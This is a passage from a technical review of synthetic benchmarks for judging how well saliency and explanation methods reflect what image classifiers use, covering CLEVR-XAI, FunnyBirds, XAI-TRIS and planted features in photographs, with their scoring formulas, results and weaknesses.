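
VEBI came first on both sets, but it beat guided backpropagation by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. It also used the class labels during training to select filters, an advantage the other methods lacked. Grad-CAM scored lower on the 12-class set, perhaps because its coarse grid can't follow a thin stem. The comparison includes no random map or edge filter, so it is hard to tell how good a score of 20% is.

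In the six-class set, only the colour of the flower differs between classes, so a network that does better than chance must be using coloured pixels. But it might use a single petal, and a faithful map of that petal would score lower for leaving out the rest of the mask. In the two-class set, a network could detect only thorns and treat a bare stem as evidence for the other class. A faithful map might then mark the stem of a plant whose mask covers the balls. Oramas and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on the flowers or test how much of the masked part it used.

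*Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar artificial dataset but labels the object's location separately from the features that distinguish the classes. A tester can then distinguish a saliency map that marks the wrong part of the object from one that misses the object, though the labels still describe the images and not the network.

### Questions about rendered scenes

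Every an8Flower image shows a single plant, so these images cannot test whether a method picks out the right object among several. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses scenes with three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. The shapes vary in colour, material, size and position, and some partly hide others. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and outputs one of 28 answers. The mask for this question covers the sphere.

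They argue that this is a better test of whether a map can pick out the right object than ordinary image classification. A classifier processes a photograph in much the same way for every class until its last layer, so even accurate maps for different classes may be similar. In their network, the question affects the processing much earlier, so different questions about the same scene should give different maps.

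The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones. Complex questions have no single obvious mask. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", one mask covers only the cube, and a wider one also covers the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues therefore score each map against several masks.

One of their scores is the share of relevance inside the mask, as in the energy pointing game. The other uses only the order of the pixels:

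rank accuracy = (number of the K most relevant pixels inside the mask) / K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. If a sphere covers 200 pixels and 150 of the map's 200 most relevant pixels are on it, the score is 0.75.

They compared ten methods on a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Samek had helped develop, did best, putting an average of 85% of its relevance on the right object. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also did well, while Grad-CAM and DeconvNet were by far the worst.

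These scores show the methods at their best, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same simple questions they used for scoring. The settings made a large difference. Integrated Gradients did well when its reference image had the average colour of the training images, but scored only 0.27 with a black one, the usual choice. SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower on the share of relevance with the settings their developers recommend. Someone explaining an ImageNet classifier cannot choose settings this way, because they have no masks of the true evidence.

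Scoring explanations against the masks assumes that the network looks at the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because an object's shadow might reveal its shape but only the object itself shows its colour. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02 on these questions. Arras and colleagues take this as evidence that the network focuses on the target object for every kind of question.

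This check is partly circular, because it uses relevance maps to confirm the masks that are supposed to test relevance maps. Rendering the scene again with one object changed would be a more independent check. If making the cyan sphere red changes the answer to a question about its colour, and changing the other objects doesn't, the network must be using the sphere.

LRP also scored higher, at 0.90, on questions the network answered with near certainty. Some of the relevance outside the mask may therefore reflect the network's uncertainty about which object to use rather than an error in the map.

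### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what the network uses instead of assuming it. They rendered 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To find how much a beak matters, they render the same bird without its beak and record how far the network's score for the species falls.

Removing a part this way leaves no grey patch, but a bird without a beak could still be unlike the images the network was trained on. Half of the training images therefore showed birds with up to five parts removed. When the remaining parts fitted several species, the network learned to treat all those species as correct. This training also encouraged the network to learn every part, because any of them could be missing.

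They add up the relevance a map puts on each part and compare the ranking of the parts with the ranking of the measured drops:

correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2, averaged over the images

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, so unrelated rankings score about 0.5. Another score, target sensitivity, uses two species that each share a different pair of parts with the pictured bird. The map for each species should assign more relevance to the parts that species shares. Guessing would also score 0.5.

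The full study covers 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows four methods that work on all three standard networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16).

| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT | Target sensitivity, VGG16 | Target sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Target sensitivity, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
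| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Grad-CAM's correctness of 0.55 on the ResNet-50 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.10, so its maps give almost no information about which parts mattered most to that network. On the ViT, its target sensitivity was no better than guessing. Integrated Gradients separated species well on all three networks but ranked parts less well. Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of every method they examined. BagNet, which was designed to be easy to explain, came first overall and also did best in their later ImageNet study.

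However, the overall score is misleading for some methods. LIME marks regions as important or unimportant without ranking them, so it scores zero for correctness and target sensitivity. With a VGG16, it scores 0.91 for finding the parts that matter but 0.30 overall.

FunnyBirds has better safeguards against hidden cues than the other artificial sets. The researchers confirmed that a network can't identify the species once all five parts are gone. They also removed each background object in turn. For every network except one, the score fell by less than 5% for at least 98% of the objects. For the remaining network, this figure was 87%.

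Measuring each part's importance by removing one part at a time is still a simplification. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. If the combinations were chosen at random, the tail and wings alone would identify about two species in five. Removing the beak may then have little effect, even if the network uses it when it is present. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, partly because most current methods give each feature a separate score anyway.

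Because the test works with named parts, it can also examine explanations that aren't heatmaps. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by matching patches of the image to similar patches from training images. On FunnyBirds, only 510 of 1,000 matched pairs shared a bird part, such as a beak, and 26.3% of the patches from the test images didn't touch any part of the bird.

### Known shapes on noise and photographs

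XAI-TRIS, by Clark and colleagues, uses much simpler objects but more difficult backgrounds. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or both of two shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L. The shapes appear on random noise, on smoothed noise or on greyscale ImageNet photographs. In three of the four tasks, the image is a weighted sum:

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

A larger α makes the shape easier to see. In the simplest task, each shape has a fixed position, so the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. The mask therefore covers both positions, which avoids the problem with the flowers and thorns. In another task, a shape can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In a third, both shapes are always present, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether both are treated the same way. Neither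 shape is informative alone, so the network has to combine them.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three kinds of network, along with four maps that ignore the network: two edge filters, random values and the image itself. They used only images that all the suitable networks classified correctly. One of their scores measures how far the relevance would have to move to fit the mask:

score = 1 − (average distance moved) / (longest distance in the image)

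The longest distance is about 89 pixels, so a map whose relevance had to move 9 pixels on average would still score 0.90, even though it would miss by more than the width of a block, which is usually 8 pixels. Another measure is the share of relevance inside the mask. It doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of a shape, so it is fairer to a network that uses only part of the shape.

No method was consistently best. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on plain noise, and an edge filter beat nearly all of them on smoothed noise when the shape could appear anywhere. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because edge filters are suited to finding a sharp shape on a smooth background. Clark and colleagues also warn that the shapes in this task were unusually easy to see, since they had raised α until the networks could solve it.

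Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the background next to a shape to estimate and subtract the background underneath it. The pixels next to the shape are suppressor variables, like the wall that helped a network correct for lighting, so Clark and colleagues count relevance assigned to them as an error even if the network used them.

The results with photographic backgrounds are also hard to interpret. The example maps for the network with only fully connected layers tended to mark the background, while those for the convolutional network did well. The background may have influenced the fully connected network, or the methods may have explained that network badly. Replacing the photograph behind the shape and measuring the change in the network's score would help show which explanation is right.

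### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Artificial images are most useful for finding failures in explanation methods. If a method is supposed to show what any network uses, one clear case where it marks something irrelevant disproves that claim, even if the image is simple. ImageNet rarely provides such a case, because when a method marks the background, the network might have used it.

A method that fails on artificial images won't necessarily fail on ImageNet, though. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods on CLEVR-XAI, but it had the best overall score of the methods tested on FunnyBirds with a VGG16. Guided backpropagation did well on CLEVR-XAI and an8Flower, although its maps of ImageNet photographs hardly change when testers randomise the network. The artificial sets differ in their networks, tasks and object sizes as well as their images, so a researcher who used only one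 could reach the opposite conclusion about either method.

Success on artificial images is even harder to transfer to photographs. A lynx in a photograph has tufted ears, a spotted coat and perhaps snow around it. These cues usually appear together, and a network can combine them in ways that nobody planned. A method that finds the one coloured part of an artificial flower hasn't been tested on such combinations.

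Making artificial images more realistic may not help much. Hesse and colleagues added photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts to FunnyBirds, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned not to use either. Networks do use backgrounds in ImageNet, where many backgrounds are related to the class. To come closer to photographs, an artificial set would need several cues that tend to occur together, and its makers would have to measure how much the network used each one. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks of natural images.

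### Planting a feature in natural images

A compromise is to add a known feature to real photographs. XAI-TRIS does this in its simplest form, but the photographs behind its shapes are unrelated to the class. In 2026, Schinagl and colleagues added a white circle to photographs of sunglasses, so the network could use both the circle and the sunglasses. This is closer to how shortcuts arise in ImageNet.

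Planting a feature also avoids the artificial fill that deletion tests otherwise need, because the tester can remove the circle by going back to the original photograph. If the score for "sunglasses" is 10 with the circle and 4 without it, the circle raised the score by 6, and a faithful map should give it considerable relevance. Putting the circle on photographs of teapots would show whether it raises the score even without sunglasses.

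For a fair comparison, the training set should include photographs of sunglasses both with and without the circle. If every one has the circle, the network might react oddly when it is missing. Adding the circle to only half of them would help, as training on incomplete birds does in FunnyBirds, but the network might then rely on it less.

With a planted circle, the tester knows the right answer only for the circle, not how much relevance the frame or the lenses should get. A bright circle is also much easier to find than the details that separate similar classes. A harder test for ImageNet-cats would be to add small dots inside the rosettes of some leopards, remove them from some jaguars, and measure how the leopard and jaguar scores change. The edits would have to be very good, because a network could learn to detect traces of editing instead of the dots.
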